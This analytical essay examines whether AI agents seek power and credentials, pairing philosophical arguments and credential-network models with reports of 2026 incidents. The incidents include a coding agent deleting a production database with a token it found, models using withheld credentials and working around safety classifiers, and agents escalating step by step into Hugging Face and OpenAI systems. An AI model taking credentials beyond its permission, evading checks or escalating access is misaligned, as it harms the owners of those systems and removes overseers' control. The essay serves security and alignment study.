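Sharadin instead objects that people who make the argument haven't said what it means to "promote" a goal. Opening an umbrella promotes the goal of staying dry unless the umbrella is full of holes. Sharadin examines accounts that define promotion as raising the probability of success and others that define it by how well an act fits the goal, and concludes that neither kind supports the claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. This does little to weaken the claim that one particular login would promote an agent's goal, since it is often obvious what the login would help with.

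### Is the access worth its cost?

Most agents with random goals would want a key if getting it had no drawbacks. But getting a real key takes time, and the attempt may fail or lead to a penalty. In the twelve-state example, we can calculate how much difference these drawbacks make.

Each end state has an independent random reward between 0 and 1, and fetching the key costs c in the same units. Fetching is optimal when the best reward behind the key beats the best open reward by more than c. If the best open reward is x, the chance that at least one of the nine locked rewards exceeds x + c is 1 − (x + c)⁹. The best of three random draws has density 3x², so

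P(fetch) = ∫ 3x² · [1 − (x + c)⁹] dx, with x running from 0 to 1 − c.

This is the chance that the best open reward is low enough for a locked reward to beat it by more than c, which is (1 − c)³, minus the chance that it is that low but none of the nine locked rewards beats it by that much. When c is 0.1, this gives 0.729 − 0.198 ≈ 0.53. When c is 0.3, it gives 0.343 − 0.113 ≈ 0.23.

The last column of the table is for an agent that values one of the twelve end states, picked at random, at 1 and the others at 0.

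| Cost of the key | Fetching is optimal, random rewards | Fetching is optimal, one acceptable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 23% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 75% |

With random rewards, the penalty for fetching the key matters at least as much as the number of end states it opens. If the key opened 45 end states instead of nine, the share of goals that favour fetching it would rise from 75% to 94% with no penalty, but only from 23% to 31% with a penalty of 0.3. With that penalty, no number of extra end states could raise the share above 34%, because the agent can often do well enough without the key. A risk of failure has a similar effect, even without a penalty. If the attempt fails with probability q and leaves the agent with nothing, fetching is optimal with probability (1 − q)³ × 9/12, which is 55% when q is 0.1 and 26% when q is 0.3. To predict whether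 an agent will seek more access, we need to know the penalties and risks it expects as well as how widely useful the access is.

An agent with only one acceptable outcome is much harder to deter, and fetches the key 75% of the time at any cost below 1. Most routine tasks have only one acceptable outcome. But the 75% figure assumes that somebody picked the task without regard to what the agent could already do. If the company has already issued the credentials the task requires, the outcome the agent wants is among the three open ones, and the agent gains nothing by fetching the key.

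The company can also make stopping more acceptable to the agent. Suppose the agent gets a payoff of 0.8 for reporting that it lacks a login and 1 for finishing the job. Then it is never rational to fetch a key if fetching it subtracts more than 0.2 from the agent's payoff.

Carlsmith analyses the same trade-off using four factors. Satisfaction is how good the agent considers its best legitimate option. Ambition is how much it values what it would gain by seizing power. Inhibition is how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, and failure aversion is how much it dislikes trying and failing. Carlsmith's example is an employee who is considering hacking into her company's payment system. She thinks she has about a 50% chance of succeeding, in which case she would get about $10 million but spend her life on the run. Whether she tries depends on how much she likes her present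 job, how much she wants the money under those conditions, how much lying and stealing bother her, and how bad it would be to get caught. All we learn from convergence is that money is useful for many goals, which is far from enough to settle whether she will try.

An older theorem includes a loss of this kind. As Thorstad describes it, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares divided an imaginary universe into regions and asked when a superintelligent agent would take resources from one region to use elsewhere. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, it takes the resources whenever it makes a net gain. If it cares by at most an amount c, it takes them whenever the gain elsewhere is greater than c. Thorstad replies that the agent's designers decide how much it cares about each region, and that if they gave enough weight to the one where people live, the agent would move resources into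 it instead.

### Would the agent's motives rule it out?

Thorstad separates the claim that certain things would help agents reach their goals from the claim that agents would pursue those things, and thinks Bostrom moves too quickly from the first to the second. An agent has many goals at once, so showing that something would help with one of them doesn't show that the agent will pursue it. For example, Thorstad would find money useful for many purposes but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too.

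Counting the possible ways to value outcomes is an especially weak way to predict whether an agent would harm people. An agent that meets an old lady could help, mug, insult or murder her. Most ways of rearranging the moral values of these acts would favour one of the three harmful ones, but Thorstad argues that this is no reason to expect a moderately decent agent to harm her. Many of the theorems describe agents without moral understanding or motivation, although even existing systems can reproduce a wide range of human moral judgements. Thorstad calls a related difficulty the wise fool problem. The theorems assume that agents are clever enough to overpower humanity but model them with simple reinforcement learning, which leaves out most of what would let them weigh reasons against doing so.

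Tarsney accepts that we can't be certain an agent will seek power, since it might have a strong aversion to doing so. But Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, an attraction to power is as likely as an aversion, so on balance agents may still lean towards power. This reply depends heavily on our ignorance, and we know more than Tarsney supposes because companies train their agents to respect people's instructions and property. We may well be unsure, though, how thoroughly the training has worked.

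Credentials are an awkward case for this kind of training. Carlsmith observes that an AI that runs a company can't be averse to every kind of power-seeking, only to the unintended kinds. Similarly, a coding agent that refused all logins would be useless, so its developers have to teach it to use some and leave others alone. Which ones it may use often depends on who issued them and for whom, and that may not be recorded anywhere nearby. Even a sound motive, such as a firm rule against theft, won't stop an agent from using a token it finds in a shared folder if it doesn't regard that as theft.

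### A modest conclusion and a strong one

The modest conclusion is that agents will seek access that helps with the task at hand. It holds when the agent plans a few steps ahead, a login would help with this particular task, getting it has little downside, and the agent has no motive that it recognises as ruling the login out. The login doesn't have to be useful for most outcomes. If a repair fails on a server that the agent can't open, we don't need a theorem to see why a login to that server would help. The theorems are more useful to a company that runs hundreds of agents on tasks it can't foresee, because they give it some reason to expect that many of those agents will find the same few credentials useful. The modest conclusion doesn't imply that the agent will want to keep the access once the task is done.

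The strong conclusion, that agents will seek control over humanity, goes much further, as Thorstad stresses. Most people pursue money to some extent, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone pursues total control over humanity, partly because most find the prospect unappealing. An argument for the strong conclusion therefore needs a stronger version of every premise.

An agent would have to plan far ahead to benefit from large-scale power-seeking. Carlsmith doubts that there is a good commercial case for AI systems that care about an unlimited future, and thinks many useful tasks are too short for such power-seeking to help. Exceptions include helping a company grow over five years and managing a retirement portfolio.

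Extra access would also have to stay useful without limit. That is plausible for calculating digits of pi, but much less so for repairing an invoicing program, where more access adds little once the program works. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that even then an agent can never be completely sure it has finished, and might use ever more resources to check. But an agent that is already 99.9% sure can gain at most a thousandth of the value of success by checking further. It would seize a data centre for that only if it saw almost no downside to doing so.

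The classic argument that an AI agent would seek power depends heavily on how easy it would be to take control. On Carlsmith's reading, it assumes a superintelligent agent that could take over the world very easily and by many different routes. Such an agent can practically ignore the risk of failure and can probably find a route that avoids whatever it is unwilling to do, so even a slight advantage from ruling the world is reason enough to take over. Without that assumption, Carlsmith thinks, the argument is much harder to make and requires looking closely at the agent's actual options and motives.

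Tarsney argues that the difficulty of ranking options by power largely disappears when one of them is near-absolute power, because an agent that could bring about almost any outcome would do well whatever it wanted. In a world of many competing powers, no agent can hope for anything close to that, and trying is dangerous. The tendency of agents with different goals to converge on seeking power may then do relatively little to help us predict what they will do.

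Someone can gain power without taking it from anyone else, as in the earlier example of the cancer researcher. But Tarsney thinks gaining power becomes at least partly a contest when people want different things and won't give way. An agent would be in that situation if it wanted to keep a login that its owner wanted to cancel.

The modest conclusion could still make the strong one more likely. The calculation above treats the difficulty of getting a key as fixed, but an agent that has picked up one login for a good reason may find the next one easier to get.

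## How can one credential lead to control of many resources?

An agent that logs in to a system can often read data it couldn't read before, and some of that data may include other credentials. A file store might contain a database password, and the database might contain a key to a payment service. How many resources the agent can reach this way depends on which credentials lead to others, and a list of each credential's permissions doesn't show that.

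### The credential network

We can represent credentials as points, with an arrow from one to another wherever holding the first lets an agent obtain the second. The agent might find the second credential in a file, receive it from a service or create it. A credential's reachable set contains that credential and every other one an agent could obtain by following arrows from it. We can compute this set by starting with the credential, adding every credential its arrows lead to, and repeating this for the newly added credentials until a round adds nothing new.

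Suppose the invoicing agent's repository token opens a settings file containing a database password, and the database contains a key to the company's mailing service. The token's reachable set has three members (the token, the password and the mailing key), although its scope covers only the repository. The mailing key's reachable set contains only itself, because it doesn't give access to the other two credentials. A reachable set is narrower than authority because it leaves out what the agent can cause without holding the relevant credential, such as getting the build system to sign and ship a changed program.

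Security researchers drew maps like this long before AI agents existed. Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009), in *Heat-ray*, mapped one large organisation over eight and a half days in March 2007. Their points were machines, accounts and groups of accounts, about 352,000 in all. Arrows ran from each machine to every account that logged in to it, because the machine stored proof of the login, and from each account to every machine it administered. Of 1,000 machines picked at random from those in use, 981 led to more than 1,000 other machines. In a separate test that assumed every machine destroyed the proof immediately after login, the median starting machine still led to over 700 others within a day.

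Simple arrows can't describe a login that requires two things at once, such as a password and a code from a phone. *Account access graphs*, a type of map for personal accounts, use junctions to show these requirements. At an "and" junction the holder needs everything that leads into it, and at an "or" junction any one thing is enough. *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024) uses these maps to score accounts, giving an "and" junction the score of its strongest part and an "or" junction the score of its weakest. A recovery option is an "or", so if an email account alone can reset a login, the account is only as secure as that email account, even if its two-step login is excellent.

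Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, apply the same logic to organisations. They look for the smallest groups of separately controlled parties that could together cause a particular action, and they include routes through recovery, updates and replacing credentials. In a model of their own company's protocol, the ordinary route needs five parties, but a route that replaces a certificate needs only three.

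### Why a few credentials matter far more than the rest

An email login is the most familiar example. *Pre-hijacked accounts* (2022) explains that when a user forgets a password, the service generally sends a secret code or link to the registered email address or phone number. Anyone with the email login can therefore get into most of the accounts registered to that address. Hammann, Crabb and colleagues call email accounts particularly critical in *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected*, and add that people also use them to sign in to other sites directly.

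Anyone who holds an administrator account that can create users can also create credentials that don't exist yet. An inventory of the company's current keys would not list them, and the new accounts may keep working after the company cancels the administrator's password.

The key that a login service uses to sign tokens gives its holder even wider access. It is a different key from the one that marks the invoicing company's updates as genuine. Servers accept the service's tokens because they carry a valid signature, so whoever holds the key can issue a token in any user's name. Cancelling those tokens one at a time achieves little while the servers still trust the key. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), which proposes a login system for agents, treats credentials that can issue tokens as a separate danger. Its first design goal is to keep all such credentials out of the process that runs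 the model.

Arrows can also appear during routine work. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, imagine an agent with permission to spend twenty dollars on one isolated cloud machine. The price, order and delivery receipt are all correct, but the machine arrives with an administrator's credential attached. Checking the purchase would not reveal the credential, and a refund might not destroy it. Nobody can in general predict what access a program will eventually gain, so a map of the network shows access at only one moment, and the agent may add arrows later.

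This concentration helps defenders too. In the organisation that Dunagan and colleagues studied, most accounts logged in to very few machines and a small number logged in to a great many. Of the machines they sampled, 981 led to over 1,000 others. They calculated that 1,745 configuration changes, in a network with 4.5 million arrows, would leave only 41 such machines. The changes had to be well chosen, because a rule of thumb that confined the most powerful and widely used accounts to one machine each, regardless of the rest of the network, left 776 of them.

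### Pooling between agents

Agents that can exchange credentials have a joint reachable set. If the network has only simple arrows, this set contains everything that any of them could have reached alone, and sharing mostly saves time because the agents don't have to repeat each other's searches. With "and" junctions, the joint set can be larger. For example, if one agent has a password and another can read the messages that contain the login codes, they can log in only by working together.

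The OpenID Foundation calls a related problem "privilege accumulation". For example, if one agent has access to email and another to the finance system, anything that can impersonate both effectively has access to everything. OpenAI says that during the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets, one of the agents it was running found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them where other agents could use them.

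A company that reviews its agents one by one can approve all of them and miss how access could spread between them. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes also mapping the agents, with an arrow between two agents if they share a resource or can message each other and the possible influence exceeds a threshold that the company sets. It is hard to know which resources count as shared, because one agent could leave a key for another in any folder that both can write to.

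### A growth model with invented numbers

A small calculation shows how sensitive accumulation is to a few rates. The numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose that each credential exposes 5 others, that 40% of those still work, and that 30% of the working ones cover a system the agent can't already enter. Each credential then leads to 5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6 useful new ones on average. Those lead to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 more, and so on. The expected total, including the first, is

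1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5.

If 80% still work, the factor is 1.2. Each round is then larger on average than the last, and the total grows without limit until the supply of new systems starts to run out.

| Share still valid | New credentials from each one | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 0.9 | 10 |
| 66% | 0.99 | 100 |
| 80% | 1.2 | no limit in the model |

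Going from 20% to 40% adds about one credential to the total, while going from 60% to 66% adds ninety. For a company close to the threshold, a small change in how promptly it cancels old keys could therefore greatly change its exposure.

Chance can make individual outcomes differ widely from the average. If each exposed credential works or fails independently, then with a factor of 0.6 the agent finds nothing useful beyond its first credential 53% of the time. Even with a factor of 1.2, the chain ends on its own in about 62% of cases.

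The model assumes that all credentials are alike, that one is enough to enter a system, that the agent tries every credential it finds, and that nobody notices and cancels any of them. Two-step logins and quick cancellation would lower the factor. It would also be lower if the agent had no use for most of what it finds, as is normal when the task is small.

It also assumes that 30% of working credentials always cover a new system. In a company with a fixed number of systems, that share falls as the agent enters more of them. If the credentials it finds are spread evenly over all the systems, a factor of 1.2 drops below 1 once the agent has entered a sixth of them, and a chain that takes off typically ends with the agent in about 31% of them.

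The model can be too optimistic because it assumes that all credentials are alike. Suppose instead that one credential in a hundred belongs to an administrator and leads to 60 others, while the rest lead to none. The average is still 0.6. But administrators log in to many machines, so their credentials turn up in more places. If an administrator's credential is three times as likely to be found as any other, it makes up 3 of every 102 finds, and the average credential found leads to about 1.8 others.

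Something like this happened with real login records. Hagberg, Lemons and colleagues (2014), in *Connected Components and Credential Hopping in Authentication Graphs*, studied Los Alamos National Laboratory, where roughly 8,000 users logged in to 10,000 computers on a working day. They started from a theorem about random networks in which each of n computers stores d credentials, drawn from m in total. Arriving at a computer with one credential gives access to d − 1 others, and each of those works on about dn/m computers, so the growth factor is

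d(d − 1)n/m.

The largest group of connected computers stays tiny when the factor is below 1, but contains a substantial share of the network when it is above 1. With 1,000 computers and 10,000 credentials, storing three credentials on each computer gives a factor of 0.6 and storing four gives 1.2, the same two values as in the invented example.

Hagberg and colleagues then replayed the real logins while limiting how many credentials each computer could store. The largest group shrank as they lowered the limit, but there was no sharp threshold, because a few widely used accounts kept the network connected. When they also limited how many computers each account could be logged in to, the threshold appeared. At a limit of three, the largest group had 26 computers, and at five it had 1,476. They pooled each working day's logins without regard to their order, so these groups overstate what an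 intruder could reach in practice.

### How many working secrets are there to find?

Two of the invented rates have rough counterparts in recent data, mostly from companies that sell tools for finding leaked secrets.

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28.65 million new secrets in public commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub during 2025, 34% more than the year before. GitGuardian also retested a set of leaked secrets it had confirmed as working in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and over 64% in January 2026. At a rate of 64%, the model's factor would be 0.96 and the expected total would be 25.

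That survival rate covers only secrets that worked when GitGuardian first checked them, and many of the secrets an agent finds will never have worked or will have expired long ago. Ganesan reports that GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, the standard that connects models to tools, and that 2,117 of them (9%) were valid. Using that share gives a factor of 0.13 and a total of 1.15. The true share may be higher because GitGuardian cannot check many kinds of secret. Neither figure measures what an agent would find inside a company's own network, where it is likely to do most of its searching.

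The figure of "5 others" is low for some machines. After malware called Shai-Hulud 2 stole secrets from developers, GitGuardian found that 44% of the affected machines held more than 10 secrets and about one in twenty held over 100. Most of these were automatic build machines rather than personal computers. In an earlier theft through Nx, a popular programming tool, the thieves collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines, or about two per machine.

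The largest count with a clearly stated method comes from Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*. Ayrey's team at Truffle Security set out to scan every public dataset on Hugging Face in 2026 and checked each candidate credential with the service that issued it. They found 221,303 different working credentials in 6,003 datasets.

The credentials' power varied widely. Among 8,557 working Google service-account keys, Ayrey reports one with the project owner role and one with full control of a cluster of machines. Of 349 working GitHub tokens, 112 could administer an organisation's account. Most of the working database logins seemed to belong to tutorials and side projects. Among databases of the most common kind, the typical one held under 3 megabytes and the largest held over 600 gigabytes.

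About 44% of the credentials appeared in more than one dataset, and one key appeared in 1,131, so an agent that searched ten datasets would keep finding the same keys. But copies make a leak very hard to undo, because deleting one leaves the rest usable until the key is cancelled.

### Four recurring failures

Ganesan looked for common causes in five incidents from 2025 and 2026 that involved coding agents or developers' credentials, and identified four classes of failure:

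- **Ambient bearer secrets.** The agent, the programs it starts and anything else on the machine can read the credentials, which then work from anywhere.
- **Controls inside the agent.** The safeguards run in the same process they are meant to restrain, so whatever subverts the agent can subvert them too.
- **Over-broad scope.** Credentials allow far more than the task requires, for far longer.
- **Missing attribution.** Services can't tell the agent's actions from its user's, and nothing ties an action to the person who authorised it.

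Ambient secrets and broad scope create most of the arrows in a credential network. In one of the five incidents, an agent had a single GitHub token that covered every repository its user could open. A malicious message in a public repository led the agent to publish the contents of private ones, which it could do without a second credential. Missing attribution gives a chain more time to grow without adding arrows, since nobody can easily tell which credential to cancel.

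The problem of ambient authority remains common because many programs still use fixed keys. Ganesan cites a security company's survey of 5,205 open-source programs that offer tools to agents, which found that 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth.

Five incidents are too few to show how common each failure is, and Ganesan chose them partly because they illustrated different mechanisms. All five involved an outside attacker, but the failure classes also apply to an agent that nobody has tricked, because it can use a readable key with a broad scope just as easily while doing its assigned task. Ganesan's remedy is a design that has not been fully implemented.

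### Access that people add

An agent can gather access to many resources without breaking a rule. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "capability creep" for access that builds up over a series of steps, each of which the system allows. Checking each step separately doesn't reveal that the combined access exceeds what anyone meant to permit.

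Owners also give an agent more access over time, usually for convenience. The practice predates AI. Dunagan and colleagues found administrators who had moved to other servers but kept their rights on the old ones. They also describe how an administrator might give a large group access to a machine before a presentation, because nobody has decided who will present, and then forget to remove it. Each decision was reasonable at the time, but the organisation had no tool to show their combined effect.

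Members of the OpenID Foundation report that identity teams get days rather than months to give agents access to company systems, so they reuse existing API keys. Removing access is slower, and GitGuardian notes that teams avoid replacing secrets because doing so could bring down a working service. Long-lived secrets made up 60% of the policy breaches in GitGuardian's data.

Agent software varies in how well it helps users withdraw permissions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between sessions, found many mechanisms for granting and checking permission but almost none for revoking it or making it expire. A permission can therefore outlast the consent behind it undetected. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed 21 research systems and open-source projects and found that few let users edit or revoke what they had granted. Most of the five commercial agents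 it examined do give users continuing control, though users may forget to use it.

Permission prompts mix the two kinds of accumulation, since the agent asks and a person agrees. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) reports that users of one company's coding agent approved 93% of its prompts. Many of those approvals may have been sensible, and some may have covered only a single action. But people rarely consider what the agent already holds when they approve a request, and in a network the value of a new credential depends heavily on that. Agents don't reliably compensate by asking for less. In tests with 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more access than they needed in over 30% of cases, even though a more limited one would have worked.

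An agent can accumulate a lot of access without trying to, so we can't infer much about its motives from its holdings alone. Suppose it requests one new permission a week and its owner approves 93% of the requests. After a year, it has about 48 permissions if the owner never removes any, but only about four if each one expires after four weeks.

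## What have AI agents done with credentials?

In most of the cases documented in 2026, the agent found and misused a credential that nobody had given it, usually one that a person had left in a file, a public dataset or a web page. Most of the accounts come from the companies that ran the agents or suffered the damage. They are fairly detailed about what the agents accessed, but contain much less information about how often this happens.

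### A deleted production database

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On a Friday afternoon in April 2026, a coding agent deleted the database that the company's customers rely on. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to April 24. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

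The agent was Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try out changes. When it ran into a credential that didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed a Railway token to send the request, so it looked for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task.

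PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane says the company didn't know that the token could also delete any volume in the account. The deletion took one request and nine seconds. Railway's backups of the volume also seemed to be gone, and the newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database, according to Tom's Hardware and *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab. Railway has since changed its API so that customers can undo a deletion within 48 hours, as they already could on its website.

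Crane and Abdelwahab agree that the agent found the token on disk and that the token's scope was far too broad, but they disagree about why it was so broad. Crane says every Railway token gives full access and users had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab says Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious, and the easiest route gave the broadest scope. Either way, PocketOS was storing something close to an administrator's key and thought it was a minor one. In a list of the company's keys by purpose, it would have looked like a harmless token for managing domains.

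Crane later asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. In what Crane calls a confession, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the rules it had broken. It is plausible that the agent guessed this, but a model can write a convincing explanation whether or not it describes what led to the action. The request and the token's scope are much better evidence.

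### Credentials in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on February 5 and described how it tested the model, and what it found, in a document called a system card. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* reports that the card described the model as sometimes "overly agentic" in coding and computer use because it took risky actions without asking first.

The American Bazaar describes two of the card's examples. In one, the model used somebody else's access token for the code-sharing site GitHub. In the other, it found a token for the messaging service Slack and used it to reach systems it wasn't meant to access. According to Claudius Papirus's video about the card, *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor*, the model's task in the first case was to propose a code change on GitHub, but it wasn't logged in. In the second, it had to consult an internal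 knowledge base but had no tool for doing so. Both cases occurred inside Anthropic. Eleven weeks after the release, the same model searched for a token at PocketOS.

In April, Anthropic reported more serious behaviour in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it shared with a limited group of outside users. Earlier versions, which Anthropic's staff were already using, had searched the computers they ran on for credentials. In several cases they obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, including those for messaging services, the system that stores the company's code, and Anthropic's API.

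Anthropic counted "a few dozen significant incidents" in internal use, nearly all of them with earlier versions. Only some involved credentials, because the total includes other kinds of recklessness, such as publishing a user's code against the user's wishes and shutting down other researchers' test runs. Anthropic doesn't report the incidents as a share of sessions. The card's figure of less than 0.001% of interactions refers to cases in which the model seemed to know that it was breaking a rule and then tried to hide it.

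Anthropic tested an early version of the model for 24 hours before letting its staff use it as an agent. Testers pressed it to steal root cryptographic keys, which many other credentials depend on for their security, and it refused. These refusals gave little warning that versions of the model would look for credentials on their own when a task got difficult. Anthropic's automated tests also didn't reveal how serious the problem was, because the behaviour occurs in long sessions on networked computers, which are hard to imitate in those tests.

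Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) suggests one way such behaviour might develop. Some training exercises in which the model operated a computer had inadvertently rewarded it for guessing credentials. Related forms of cheating then appeared in exercises that weren't part of its training. Anthropic checked every exercise of this type and removed the faulty ones from future training.

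The same card reports that in internal use the model occasionally worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or started helper agents with those checks turned off. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single model responses), or fewer than 100 per million. The figure doesn't measure credential misuse. It also doesn't show what share of tasks were affected, since an agent may produce hundreds of responses during one task.

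### Exposed keys and the FBI's crime statistics

In early September, Reuters reported that thousands of agents, apparently OpenAI's, had used an obscure German wiki to trade answers during a timed test. Volunteers then searched the web for other traces, such as the odd names the agents gave themselves and phrases they reused. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), one group found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites.

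Researcher Kenneth DeGraff found that OpenAI's agents had been looking for API keys left exposed online. The agents used these keys to query a website where the FBI publishes US crime statistics (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). One of the keys was on a little-known code-sharing page on GitHub.

The researchers stress that the agents "did not hack a private FBI database" and only got around restrictions on automated use. The figures are public and almost anyone can get a key, so the keys gave the agents very little that an ordinary visitor couldn't have had. The main effect was probably that the site's logs recorded the agents' queries under the key owners' names.

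The agents also exposed at least one key more widely. DeGraff linked them to a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University, which showed tens of thousands of requests for a single campus news address. Through these requests, the agents wrote their crime-data queries and one user's access key into a log that anyone could read. The key's owner may not have known.

Outside researchers established these facts and inferred that the agents were OpenAI's. They believe this group was separate from the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because it had permission to use the web. PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* reports that OpenAI told Reuters it had "not identified other activity matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face". That leaves open whether OpenAI accepts the findings about the keys.

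### A security exercise that reached real companies

Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The model's task in each exercise was to retrieve a secret string from a fictional target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. As is normal in such tests, they ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

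The clearest case of credential use involved Claude Mythos 5. The model needed a phone number to register an email address. It tried to pay for one with credentials for online payment services, and it also looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email provider and used it to open an account at PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It published a malicious package there, and 15 systems installed it. One of those systems leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a real security company's database.

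The PyPI account only gave the model permission to upload files to a public website, but uploading a package gave it the authority to run its own code on the computers of people who installed it. The model didn't have to steal this credential, because PyPI issues one to anyone who registers.

The other incidents also involved real harm or intrusion. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name resembled the fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model got into accounts belonging to several unrelated parties and stopped when it identified the accounts as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

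Anthropic established the facts from its own records. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the January incident with the early version of Opus 4.6. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases of similar severity. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate independently.

Anthropic also revised its account of what the models believed. In July it said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of a simulation. By September it thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs, since they had disregarded strong evidence that the targets were real. The same caution applies to Crane's reading of the PocketOS agent's confession.

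### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The July intrusion into Hugging Face was the most extensive of these cases. It began during ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without its products' standing instructions, automatic review of risky actions, or classifiers that block dangerous requests. Most of the activity came from agents built on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Other agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to customers in a version with more safeguards. The agents were looking for solutions to their test tasks.

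OpenAI had issued the first credential itself. The agents weren't supposed to reach the internet freely, but many could download software from an internal package store using a shared login. In May they started using it to leave one another notes, which grew into a message board. On June 26 they used the login to obtain an administrator's token for the store and then created two administrator accounts. The store stopped working under heavy activity on July 4. OpenAI took it offline the next day, revoked the agents' credentials, and stopped giving them the shared login when it rebuilt the store.

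Some agents had also used other people's credentials before July. On May 13, an agent looking for a missing file used a Hugging Face user's token that was already exposed online. On May 26, other agents found six such tokens and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting the May 26 activity to the later intrusion.

On July 8, agents reached the internet again through another flaw in the package store. The next day they found a leaked login for an account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. For four days they used the account to store files, including more credentials.

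On July 10, an agent found the 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset, checked that they allowed writing to the site, and posted them on the message board. The tokens belonged to ordinary users, so they didn't give direct access to Hugging Face's internal systems. Agents used the ability to upload data together with flaws in the site's software, and by 05:04 UTC on July 11 the message board held credentials for the systems that run the site.

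At 16:07 that afternoon, an agent ran its first command on a worker, one of the machines that process users' datasets. Agents eventually ran code on 41 workers. A little over four hours after the first command, they had a key to Hugging Face's code repositories and another to its virtual private network (VPN), which connects authorised computers to internal systems.

Around midnight, an agent used a credential from the company's access management tool to list about 54 destinations, which was mostly useful for seeing where it could go next. OpenAI says this gave the agent "administrator-equivalent" access to one cluster, a group of machines that run programs together, but in one passage describes the access as read-only. Early on July 12, agents started their own programs in two other connected clusters, which shows they could also make changes there. They had gone from one worker to administrative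 access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

The agents continued to collect credentials on July 12, including logins for production databases, tokens for the company's internal messaging service, and dozens of API keys for outside services. They also obtained signing material, which they used to forge a token and download a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. They used the VPN key to connect a machine outside the company to its internal network. They downloaded four private code repositories and altered a private repository, but the change never reached the live site.

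One of the GPT-5.6 agents obtained temporary credentials for a single worker and could read information about that machine. It also tried to list the rest of the cluster and read the secrets stored there, but was denied access. Another GPT-5.6 agent took a production credential that other agents had shared on the message board and used it to read ten rows of a protected dataset.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on July 16, before the company knew whose agents were responsible. The company's staff had detected the intrusion and used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets. The company revoked and replaced the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines.

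### A new administrator credential on July 19

Agents were also gaining access to OpenAI's own systems. On July 13 they took the key that the package store used to sign its administrators' tokens. Signing material from this earlier activity, together with code for making tokens, remained in a part of the store that agents could read without logging in.

On July 19, agents built on a different internal model found these leftovers during a separate test and used them to create a new administrator credential, which the store accepted. OpenAI notes that the agents didn't need to maintain a hidden foothold, because they could create new credentials at any time.

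The same day, agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI cluster and read 956 secrets from the service where the company keeps its credentials. These included credentials for a security monitoring tool. OpenAI's staff received an alert about unusual activity at 12:03 UTC and began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. Early on July 20, they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created in OpenAI's systems and disabled 311 repositories that had served as the message board. OpenAI says none of this activity affected its customers' data.

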